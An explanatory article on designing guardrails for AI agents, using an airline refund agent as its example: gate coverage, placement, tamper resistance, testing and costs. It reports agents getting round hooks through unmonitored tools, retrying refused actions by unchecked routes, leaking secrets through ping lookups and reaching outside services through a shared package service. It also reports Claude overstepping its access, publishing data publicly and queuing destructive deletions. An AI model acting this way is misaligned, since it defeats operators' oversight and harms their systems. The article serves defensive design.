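A gate checks only the calls that reach it, so it can miss violations even when all its decisions are correct. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (2026), Markus Eisele describes trying to keep a coding agent away from a project's configuration. He wrote a hook that rejected edits outside two source folders and attached it to the tool `write_file`. The agent made its edits with a different tool, `apply_diff`, so the hook never ran. The edits were harmless, and Eisele found the gap when he looked through the tool calls.

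Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that pass through a gate, whether or not the gate judges them correctly. Suppose an agent attempts $v$ violations, the gate sees a share $q$ of them, and it catches a share $c$ of those it sees. The number that get through is

$$v \times (1 - q \times c)$$

With 100 attempts, $q = 0.9$ and $c = 0.95$, an average of 14.5 get through. Ten of these never reach the gate, and the gate passes the other 4.5. If the gate blocked every attempt that reached it, 10 would still get through, whereas sending every attempt through the gate with $c$ unchanged would reduce the average to 5.

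The formula treats $q$ as fixed, but agents sometimes respond to a refusal by trying another route. In this example the gate refuses 85.5 attempts. If the agent retries one in ten of them by a route the gate doesn't check, the total number that get through rises to about 23. An attacker who knows about the gap will use it every time, which brings $q$ close to zero.

### Fifteen paths and eight placements

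*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) examines how a gate's position affects its coverage. It lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool or a network connection opened by a script. It compares eight placements, from no gate to a gate in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and the network. The table shows how many paths each placement checks, according to the paper's design analysis. The counts leave out paths where the answer depends on how a company sets up its system.

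| Placement | Paths checked | What the gate can read |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Contents of the tool call |
| The same, with direct internet access blocked | 1 | Contents of the tool call |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, with direct internet access blocked | 3 | Contents of the tool call |
| Framework's own permission chain | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
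| Permission chain and a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the framework | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | Files, network addresses and process history |

Five paths escape checks placed anywhere except in the kernel. One is a program that keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended. Adding a gateway to the permission chain doesn't cover any more paths, because the gateway only checks calls that the permission chain already covers. The only path that a kernel check definitely misses is a tool that works entirely in the framework's own memory. The framework can check that tool, so the two placements complement each other.

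Checking only a few paths can be enough. If the airline's agent can only call three remote tools through a gateway, the gateway checks the only path the agent has. A coding agent with a shell can use most of the other paths, which the gateway doesn't check. The airline should therefore list what its agent can do, use the list to choose where to place its checks, and review the choice whenever somebody adds a tool.

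To test their analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions through real products, including Microsoft's governance toolkit, with no language model involved. An action that bypasses a gate doesn't appear in the gate's own log, so they used a separate sensor to record what happened at the kernel. They counted an action as a bypass if the sensor recorded it taking effect and the gate had made no decision about it. The results matched the analysis for the kinds of action they tested. With a permission chain and a gateway in place, all seven tool calls passed through a check, but the other eight actions, such as writing a file or opening a network connection, took effect without one.

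However, the 15 actions tested covered only four of the 15 paths, so the counts for the other eleven rest on reasoning alone. The kernel's count of 13 is an upper limit, because a product detects only the events its developers chose to monitor. The one kernel-level product in the test missed 8 of the 15 actions: all seven tool calls and one network message. It checked seven of the eight actions that the permission chain and gateway had missed, so combining it with them would have covered 14 of the 15. An action counted as checked if it reached a gate, whether or not the gate's decision was correct.

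### What a call means and what it does

The framework receives a refund as a tool name, a booking number and an amount. At the kernel level, the same refund appears as a program connecting to a network address, so a check there can't distinguish a $120 refund from a $1,200 one. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents' actions, concludes that a kernel-level gate on its own can enforce fixed bans on files or addresses, but can't determine whether an action fits the user's request.

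Checks on tool calls have the opposite weakness, since a harmless-looking call can start a program that does something else. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the kernel-level product that Toyoda and colleagues tested, and measures how much this weakness matters. Zheng and colleagues had a coding agent break each of 38 rules from real projects in three ways: through an ordinary tool call, through a script it had written earlier, and through a file that looked harmless to run. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34–40% for three kinds of check on tool calls, which caught almost none of the hidden ones. Zheng and colleagues designed this test around indirect routes, so the difference would be smaller for an agent that rarely runs scripts.

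ActPlane still has trouble recognizing what an action means, so a rule that looks for the program `git` misses another program that does the same job. The kernel also normally returns only an error code when it blocks an action. In the cases ActPlane detected, agents went on to comply 31.4% of the time after a bare refusal and 97.7% of the time when the refusal explained the rule. A kernel-level gate therefore needs extra software to explain its refusals to the agent.

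Some newer designs combine the two views. *AgentKernel* (2026) checks the tool call and its context, then uses the result to determine which operations the tool needs. The kernel blocks all others. *Tether* (2026) instead traces a command's requests to the kernel and infers simpler actions from them, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. *AgentBouncer* (2026) has a language model judge requests that its standard profile doesn't cover, with the agent's task as context. It reuses each answer for the rest of the run and can extend permission for one file to a whole folder, so one wrong approval may let many later actions through.

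More simply, the airline can have its gateway check the refund's amount and use a network rule to let only the gateway connect to the payment system. The network rule blocks every other route to a refund without having to identify which requests are refunds.

### Who controls the gate

Checking more of an agent's actions helps little if the agent can switch the checks off. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to test. For an agent, the first two conditions depend largely on who can edit the rules, where the checks run and who holds the credentials.

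| Gate | Who can edit its rules | Where it runs | Who holds the payment password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool dependency | Anyone who can change the tool or its stored approvals | With the tool, preferably on a separate server | The tool |
| Interceptor | Anyone who can change the framework's code or settings | In the framework, often on the same machine as the agent's commands | Usually the framework or a local tool |
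| External validator | The team that runs it | In a separate process | The gateway |

An interceptor is the easiest of these for a coding agent to disable, unless an administrator keeps the interceptor's rules where the agent can't change them, as with Claude Code's managed settings. According to Anthropic, administrators can also use the `allowManagedHooksOnly` setting to block hooks from user and project settings. ActPlane loads the administrator's rules before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules but can't remove or weaken the ones it inherits. Letting the agent add rules is useful because it often has information the administrator lacks, such as which command runs a project's tests.

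Both the gate's rules and the process that runs the gate need protection. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes its toolkit as middleware rather than isolation, and recommends containers and network rules underneath it. The audit log should also be out of the agent's reach. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps both policies and audit records outside the agents and the programs that carry out their actions.

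Moving a gate to another machine doesn't help if the agent can get a more powerful service to act for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a shared service that supplied software packages. According to the paper, this service could make outside requests for them, and its shared storage let supposedly isolated agents communicate. The airline's gateway would create a similar gap if it offered a tool that forwards any web request and attaches the payment password. Every service the agent can reach is part of the boundary and needs its own restrictions.

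A proxy can protect code the way the gateway protects the payment password. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for Git, the program developers use to track and share code. The agent has a credential that works only with the proxy. When the agent sends a change, the proxy checks that the change is going to the permitted branch, then attaches the real GitHub token. The agent's own credential should expire when the task ends. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't track which tokens an agent still holds, so an agent that needed email access for one task may keep it during the next.

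The third condition is that the mechanism be small enough to test, which is a reason not to confine an agent with a large general-purpose service, such as the package service in the OpenAI incident.

### Giving the agent fewer paths

Removing one of an agent's ways to take an action is usually easier than monitoring it. An airline agent that looks up bookings, cancels them and pays refunds needs a narrow tool for each job and a way to reach staff. If a developer also gives it a tool that runs any database command, the agent can cancel a booking directly in the database, and a hook on the cancellation tool never runs. *Kairos* (2026) goes further and isolates the agent, so that everything it sends or receives crosses one monitored boundary, whichever tool or program it uses.

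A coding agent needs general tools, so its limits have to apply to whatever those tools start. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the operating system enforces the sandbox's file and network limits on every shell command and its child processes. Claude Code's built-in file tools are a separate route to the same files, and the University of Vermont warns its users that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other. Even a check that covers both routes can miss a protected file that is reached indirectly. Eisele's hook, for example, had to follow symbolic links, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a protected file.

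Network access should be off unless the task needs it. Codex's default sandbox works this way. OpenAI applies its rules about permitted destinations to both a command and the programs it starts. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, it allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Such a restriction may not cover every process. GitHub states that the firewall for its Copilot agent covers processes started through the shell tool, but not MCP servers or programs that run during setup. An allowed program can also leak data. Claude Code once let agents run `ping`, a connection test, without approval. An attacker could get the agent to ping a computer name that contained a secret, and looking up that name would send the secret to the attacker's server.

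Network and file limits also depend on each other. Anthropic points out that without network limits an agent could send out the user's private keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. The files that define both sets of limits should be read-only for the agent, and an administrator should load them before the agent starts.

### Testing with a forbidden action

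A missing check can look like a working one. If nobody loads a policy into Microsoft's toolkit, it allows every action by default, but the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Updates can also leave actions unchecked. When a Claude Code plugin supplies a tool server, the tools' full names include the plugin's name, so a hook written for the old names no longer matches.

Toyoda and colleagues guarded against this before every measurement by sending an action that the policy had to refuse. They continued only once the gate had refused it and the refusal had appeared in the log. The airline can run the same test on a dummy booking with a refund limit of $120:

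```
def gate_is_live():
    bad = send_call("refund", TEST_BOOKING, 1200)
    if not bad.refused or not in_gate_log(bad.id, "deny"):
        return False
    if payment_exists(bad.id):
        return False
    good = send_call("refund", TEST_BOOKING, 120)
    return payment_exists(good.id)
```

The test checks for a payment because a gate might log a refusal without stopping the action. It also includes a permitted refund to catch a gate that blocks allowed actions. Eisele's hook had this second fault, which a test of only forbidden edits would have missed. After he attached the hook to more tools, it blocked an edit that his policy allowed because it looked for the call's arguments under the wrong name.

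The test should send the call directly rather than ask the model for a refund, since the model might decline before any call reaches the gate. It should also try other ways the agent could issue a refund, such as a script that contacts the payment system. The airline should run the test on a schedule and after every change to the framework, the policy or the list of tools, and reset the dummy booking each time.

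Each day, the airline can also check coverage by comparing the agent's refunds in the payment provider's records with the approvals in the gate's log. Suppose the provider recorded 2,000 refunds and only 1,940 have a matching approval. The other 60 either bypassed the gate or are missing from its log. The comparison has to use the provider's records because the framework may not have recorded refunds that bypassed it.

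Neither test will detect a missing rule. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising agents' calls, notes that a monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from its policy. If the airline forgets to forbid refunds on bookings under investigation for fraud, those refunds will pass through the gate, receive a valid approval and match the provider's records.

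## What gates cost and which rules deserve one

Adding a rule to a prompt takes a minute, but a gate for the same rule takes engineering time to build and test. The gate also delays each call, blocks some actions that the policy allows, and needs an update whenever the policy changes. If it requires approval, someone has to review the requests. For some rules, these drawbacks outweigh the damage the gate prevents.

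### False blocks and delay

False blocks add up over a long task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. The rate per call can be much lower. If each run had 20 calls, wrongly flagging 1.7% of calls would produce that figure.

Reducing false blocks usually means missing more violations. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a model that judges the agent's actions in two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage rechecks whatever it flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The miss rates are based on only 52 real examples. A false block in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, because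 the agent finds another route, whereas at the airline it may deny a customer a refund.

Checks written in code stay fast even as rules accumulate. Zheng and colleagues found that 32 rules in the kernel lengthened a replay of an agent's actions by 1.9%. A model judge adds much more delay. With *AgentBouncer*, the average coding task took 108 seconds instead of 60 and cost 38% more. The best compromise is to call the model rarely, as *Agent-Sentry* (2026) does. Its judge takes 1.2 seconds per call, but code handles all but 3.1% of decisions, so the average delay is 0.073 seconds per run.

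Refusals can cost more than the check itself. According to *PolicyGuard*, 200 airline conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $47.07 without a check, $50.26 with a model judge and $58.76 with code guards. The guards' refusals made many conversations longer, which probably explains the guards' higher cost. With GPT 5.4, the code guards were cheaper than the judge.

### Keeping the rules up to date

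Suppose the airline extends free cancellation from 24 to 48 hours. If the rule is only in the prompt, someone edits one line, but if it also has a gate, they have to change the code, its tests and the refusal message too. Until they do, the gate will refuse legitimate cancellations on the second day, even if the agent understands the new policy. According to *NOMOS*, hand-written gates move the bottleneck from the model to the policy engineer.

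In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) illustrates the work involved with a six-week log of failures and fixes in his own repository, which three agent tools edited daily. A hook against destructive commands blocked a harmless documentation edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and the same false block recurred weeks later. The hook also missed `git reset --hard` when an option came between `git` and `reset`. Another fix, a timer that kept files in sync, caused conflicts while agents were working.

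*VEPA* (2026) notes that a rule added for a new failure can contradict other rules or overturn decisions that the old policy got right. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), developers deal with this by changing only a copy of the active policy and testing it against set standards for security, usefulness, reliability and delay. They then run the copy alongside the active policy and examine the cases where the two disagree. If the copy fails, the active policy stays as it was.

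Prompts need upkeep too. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over the file's life. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why they added an instruction, so they can't tell whether it is safe to remove. In an artificial test where agents maintained prompts over 51 rounds, the prompts ended up 211.3% larger than necessary without comments, but 1.4% larger when each instruction had a comment recording the reason for it. The agent following the instructions never saw the comments, and performance was the same.

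A gate should have the same kind of note, stating the policy sentence it enforces, the incident that prompted it and the model in use at the time.

### Approval fatigue

When a gate requires a person's approval, its accuracy depends on that person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval requests in 15 production systems. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of their approval requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

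Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful.

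Still, developers describe similar habits. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval and 31 in which the request didn't make the command's effect clear.

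Letting people set rules in advance may not solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about (133 of 199), while people who reviewed every action one by one approved 40%. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate, since a traveller might welcome a call to confirm the flight.

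The airline should have code refuse what the policy forbids, then allow what is routine, and send only the remaining cases to staff. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends this order and sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It warns that very fine categories become a burden to maintain.

### A break-even rule

A simple calculation can show whether a gate is worth having. Let $v$ be the share of calls that break the rule, $s$ the share of those that the gate stops, and $L$ the average loss from a violation. Let $f$ be the share of permitted calls that the gate wrongly blocks, $B$ the average cost of a false block, and $k$ the running cost per call. The gate pays when

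$$v \times s \times L > (1 - v) \times f \times B + k$$

The left side is the loss the gate prevents per call, and the right side is its cost. The table applies this comparison to two invented cases.

| | Refund limit | Baggage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Violating calls, $v$ | 2% | 0.2% |
| Share stopped, $s$ | 95% | 95% |
| Loss per violation, $L$ | $400 | $10 |
| False-block rate, $f$ | 1% | 4% |
| Cost of a false block, $B$ | $5 | $5 |
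| Running cost per call, $k$ | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| **Loss prevented per 1,000 calls** | **$7,600** | **$19** |
| **Cost of the gate per 1,000 calls** | **$59** | **about $210** |

The running cost is mostly upkeep. For example, $200 of maintenance a month comes to one cent per call if the agent makes 20,000 calls a month. Building the gate is a one-off cost. If the refund gate took $4,000 of engineering time, it would pay for itself after about 530 calls, but the baggage gate would never recover its building cost.

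The value of $s$ has to include violations that never reach the gate, so poor coverage lowers it. The value of $v$ is hard to know in advance, because violations are often silent. The airline can run the gate without enforcement at first and have someone review a sample of the calls it would have refused. If a share $p$ of those refusals are correct, and the running cost is negligible, the gate pays when

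$$p > \frac{B}{L + B}$$

The gate for the refund limit is worthwhile if more than 1.2% of its refusals are correct. The threshold for the baggage rule is 33%, but only about 4.5% of refusals would be correct in the invented case, close to the 5% that Reddy and colleagues measured for their real baggage gate.

By the same calculation, approval fatigue can make manual reviews cost more than they save. Suppose staff review every refund by hand at 50 cents each, or $500 per 1,000 refunds. If they catch 17% of the improper ones, as Anthropic's testers did early on, they prevent $1,360 in losses. If their attention drops and they catch 5%, they prevent $400, which is less than the reviews cost.

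If an agent deletes a production database once in 100,000 calls, the logs may contain no example, and the estimate of $v$ will be zero. For such rare disasters, it is safer to choose the type of enforcement based only on how bad a violation would be. Agentic Patterns' *Three-Tier Enforcement* suggests a written guideline if a violation would be an inconvenience, a hook if it would waste time, and a hard block by the operating system or platform if it would cause a security incident, data loss or downtime.

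Another approach is to count mistakes. In a discussion webchick started on the site of Drupal, a system for building websites, the developer Alex UA proposed considering a hook once experts have corrected an agent three times on the same rule. This works for mistakes that do little harm, such as breaches of coding style, but an airline shouldn't wait for three bad refunds before adding a hook.

### Assigning the refund agent's rules

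The choice of mechanism depends mainly on which facts the rule needs and who controls them.

| Rule | Mechanism | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Be patient with bereaved customers. | Prompt | No program can decide this. |
| Charge the right baggage fee. | Prompt | Mistakes are cheap, and false blocks would cost more. |
| Refund only a cancelled booking or a duplicate charge. | Dependency | One of these conditions must hold before the refund. |
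| Get the customer's confirmation. | Dependency | A button in the app can issue the approval that the refund tool requires. |
| Keep the refund within the booking's limit. | Interceptor | The amount and the booking record settle it. |
| Refund only the customer's own booking. | Interceptor | The framework knows who is logged in. |
| Keep a customer's refunds within a yearly limit. | Validator | Several agents may pay refunds, so they need a shared total. |
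| Pay nothing on bookings under investigation for fraud. | Validator | The fraud team can control the rule and its records. |

If the airline can change the refund tool, the limit and the ownership check belong in the tool instead. With the invented figures, the baggage rule would deserve a gate if the airline could cut the check's false-block rate from 4% to below about 0.2%.

### Why gated rules should stay in the prompt

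Most gated rules should also appear in the prompt, so that the agent is less likely to promise the customer something a gate will block. The agent will also make fewer forbidden requests, which means fewer refusals and extra turns.

Each layer can also compensate when another fails. Agentic Patterns gives the example of a ban on sending changes directly to a project's main branch. The instruction file tells the agent to create a separate branch and request a review. A hook blocks commands that would change the main branch, and the repository rejects any that get past the hook. Only the instruction gives the agent the right procedure before it makes a mistake.

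The prompt can be brief, for instance "Every refund has a limit, which `check_refund` returns." The detailed conditions can then stay in the code, so staff update them in only one place. Copies of the same fact easily become inconsistent. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi classed 48 of 118 recorded failures as outdated documentation, although 35 of those came from audits on a single day.

The fraud rule is an exception. A customer might get the agent to reveal that a booking is under investigation, so the agent should see only an instruction to pass the case to staff.

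### Will better models make gates unnecessary?

Better models avoid some old mistakes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, running each task three times with its fix and three times without. The agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without the fix. Three runs are too few to show that a problem has gone, but the results suggest that some rules are no longer needed.

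However, a model has to be extremely reliable before a gate becomes unnecessary for a rule that is expensive to break. With the invented refund figures, the gate is still worth its cost if only one call in 6,300 breaks the rule. Current agents are often much less reliable than that. Reddy and colleagues' gates still caught GPT-5.2 attempting forbidden changes. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an agent built on the open model Qwen3-235B made wrong or unnecessary changes in 54 of 100 airline conversations.

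Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 running units of software and had queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs. In the third, it needed read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. Companies tend to give more capable agents larger jobs and wider access, so $L$ can rise while $v$ falls.

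Some failures also have little to do with the model's general ability. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's fourth completed task, the agent had to add a new file of instructions. It left outdated file counts elsewhere in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check, but corrected them in both runs it completed with the check.

Model upgrades are therefore a reason to retest gates and remove those that are no longer worth keeping. Retesting can be cheap. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 test sessions took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The airline could replay past violations with the new model in a test environment where the gates record their verdicts but don't enforce them.

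### Letter, purpose and the model's judgement

An agent can satisfy every gate and still defeat the purpose of a policy. The airline policy in τ²-bench forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows the customer to upgrade the cabin. In one task, the benchmark's solution is to upgrade the ticket and then change the flights. When an agent in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* requested the flight change first, the gate blocked it, but the rule no longer applies after an upgrade. The airline may intend this, because the customer has paid for a more flexible ticket. But if customers could later reverse the upgrade for a full refund, they would get the flight change for nothing, and a gate that checks each step separately would allow it.

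An action can also be permitted without being what the user wanted, and *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish the two. This is difficult even for a model judge. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

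These cases are a good argument against relying on gates alone, but removing the gates would not improve the agent's judgement. The prompt should explain what a rule is for, and the refusal message can help too. Anthropic's refusal message tells the agent to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.

Designers may also stop paying attention to the model's judgement once gates catch its mistakes, because gates keep those mistakes out of the final results. Suppose a model update makes the airline's agent request ten times as many forbidden refunds. If the gate stops nearly all of them, the airline's losses may barely change. But the same decline in judgement could affect how the agent treats bereaved customers, where no gate applies. The airline should therefore track the gate's refusals per 1,000 calls as well as losses, and investigate any sharp rise before keeping the new model.
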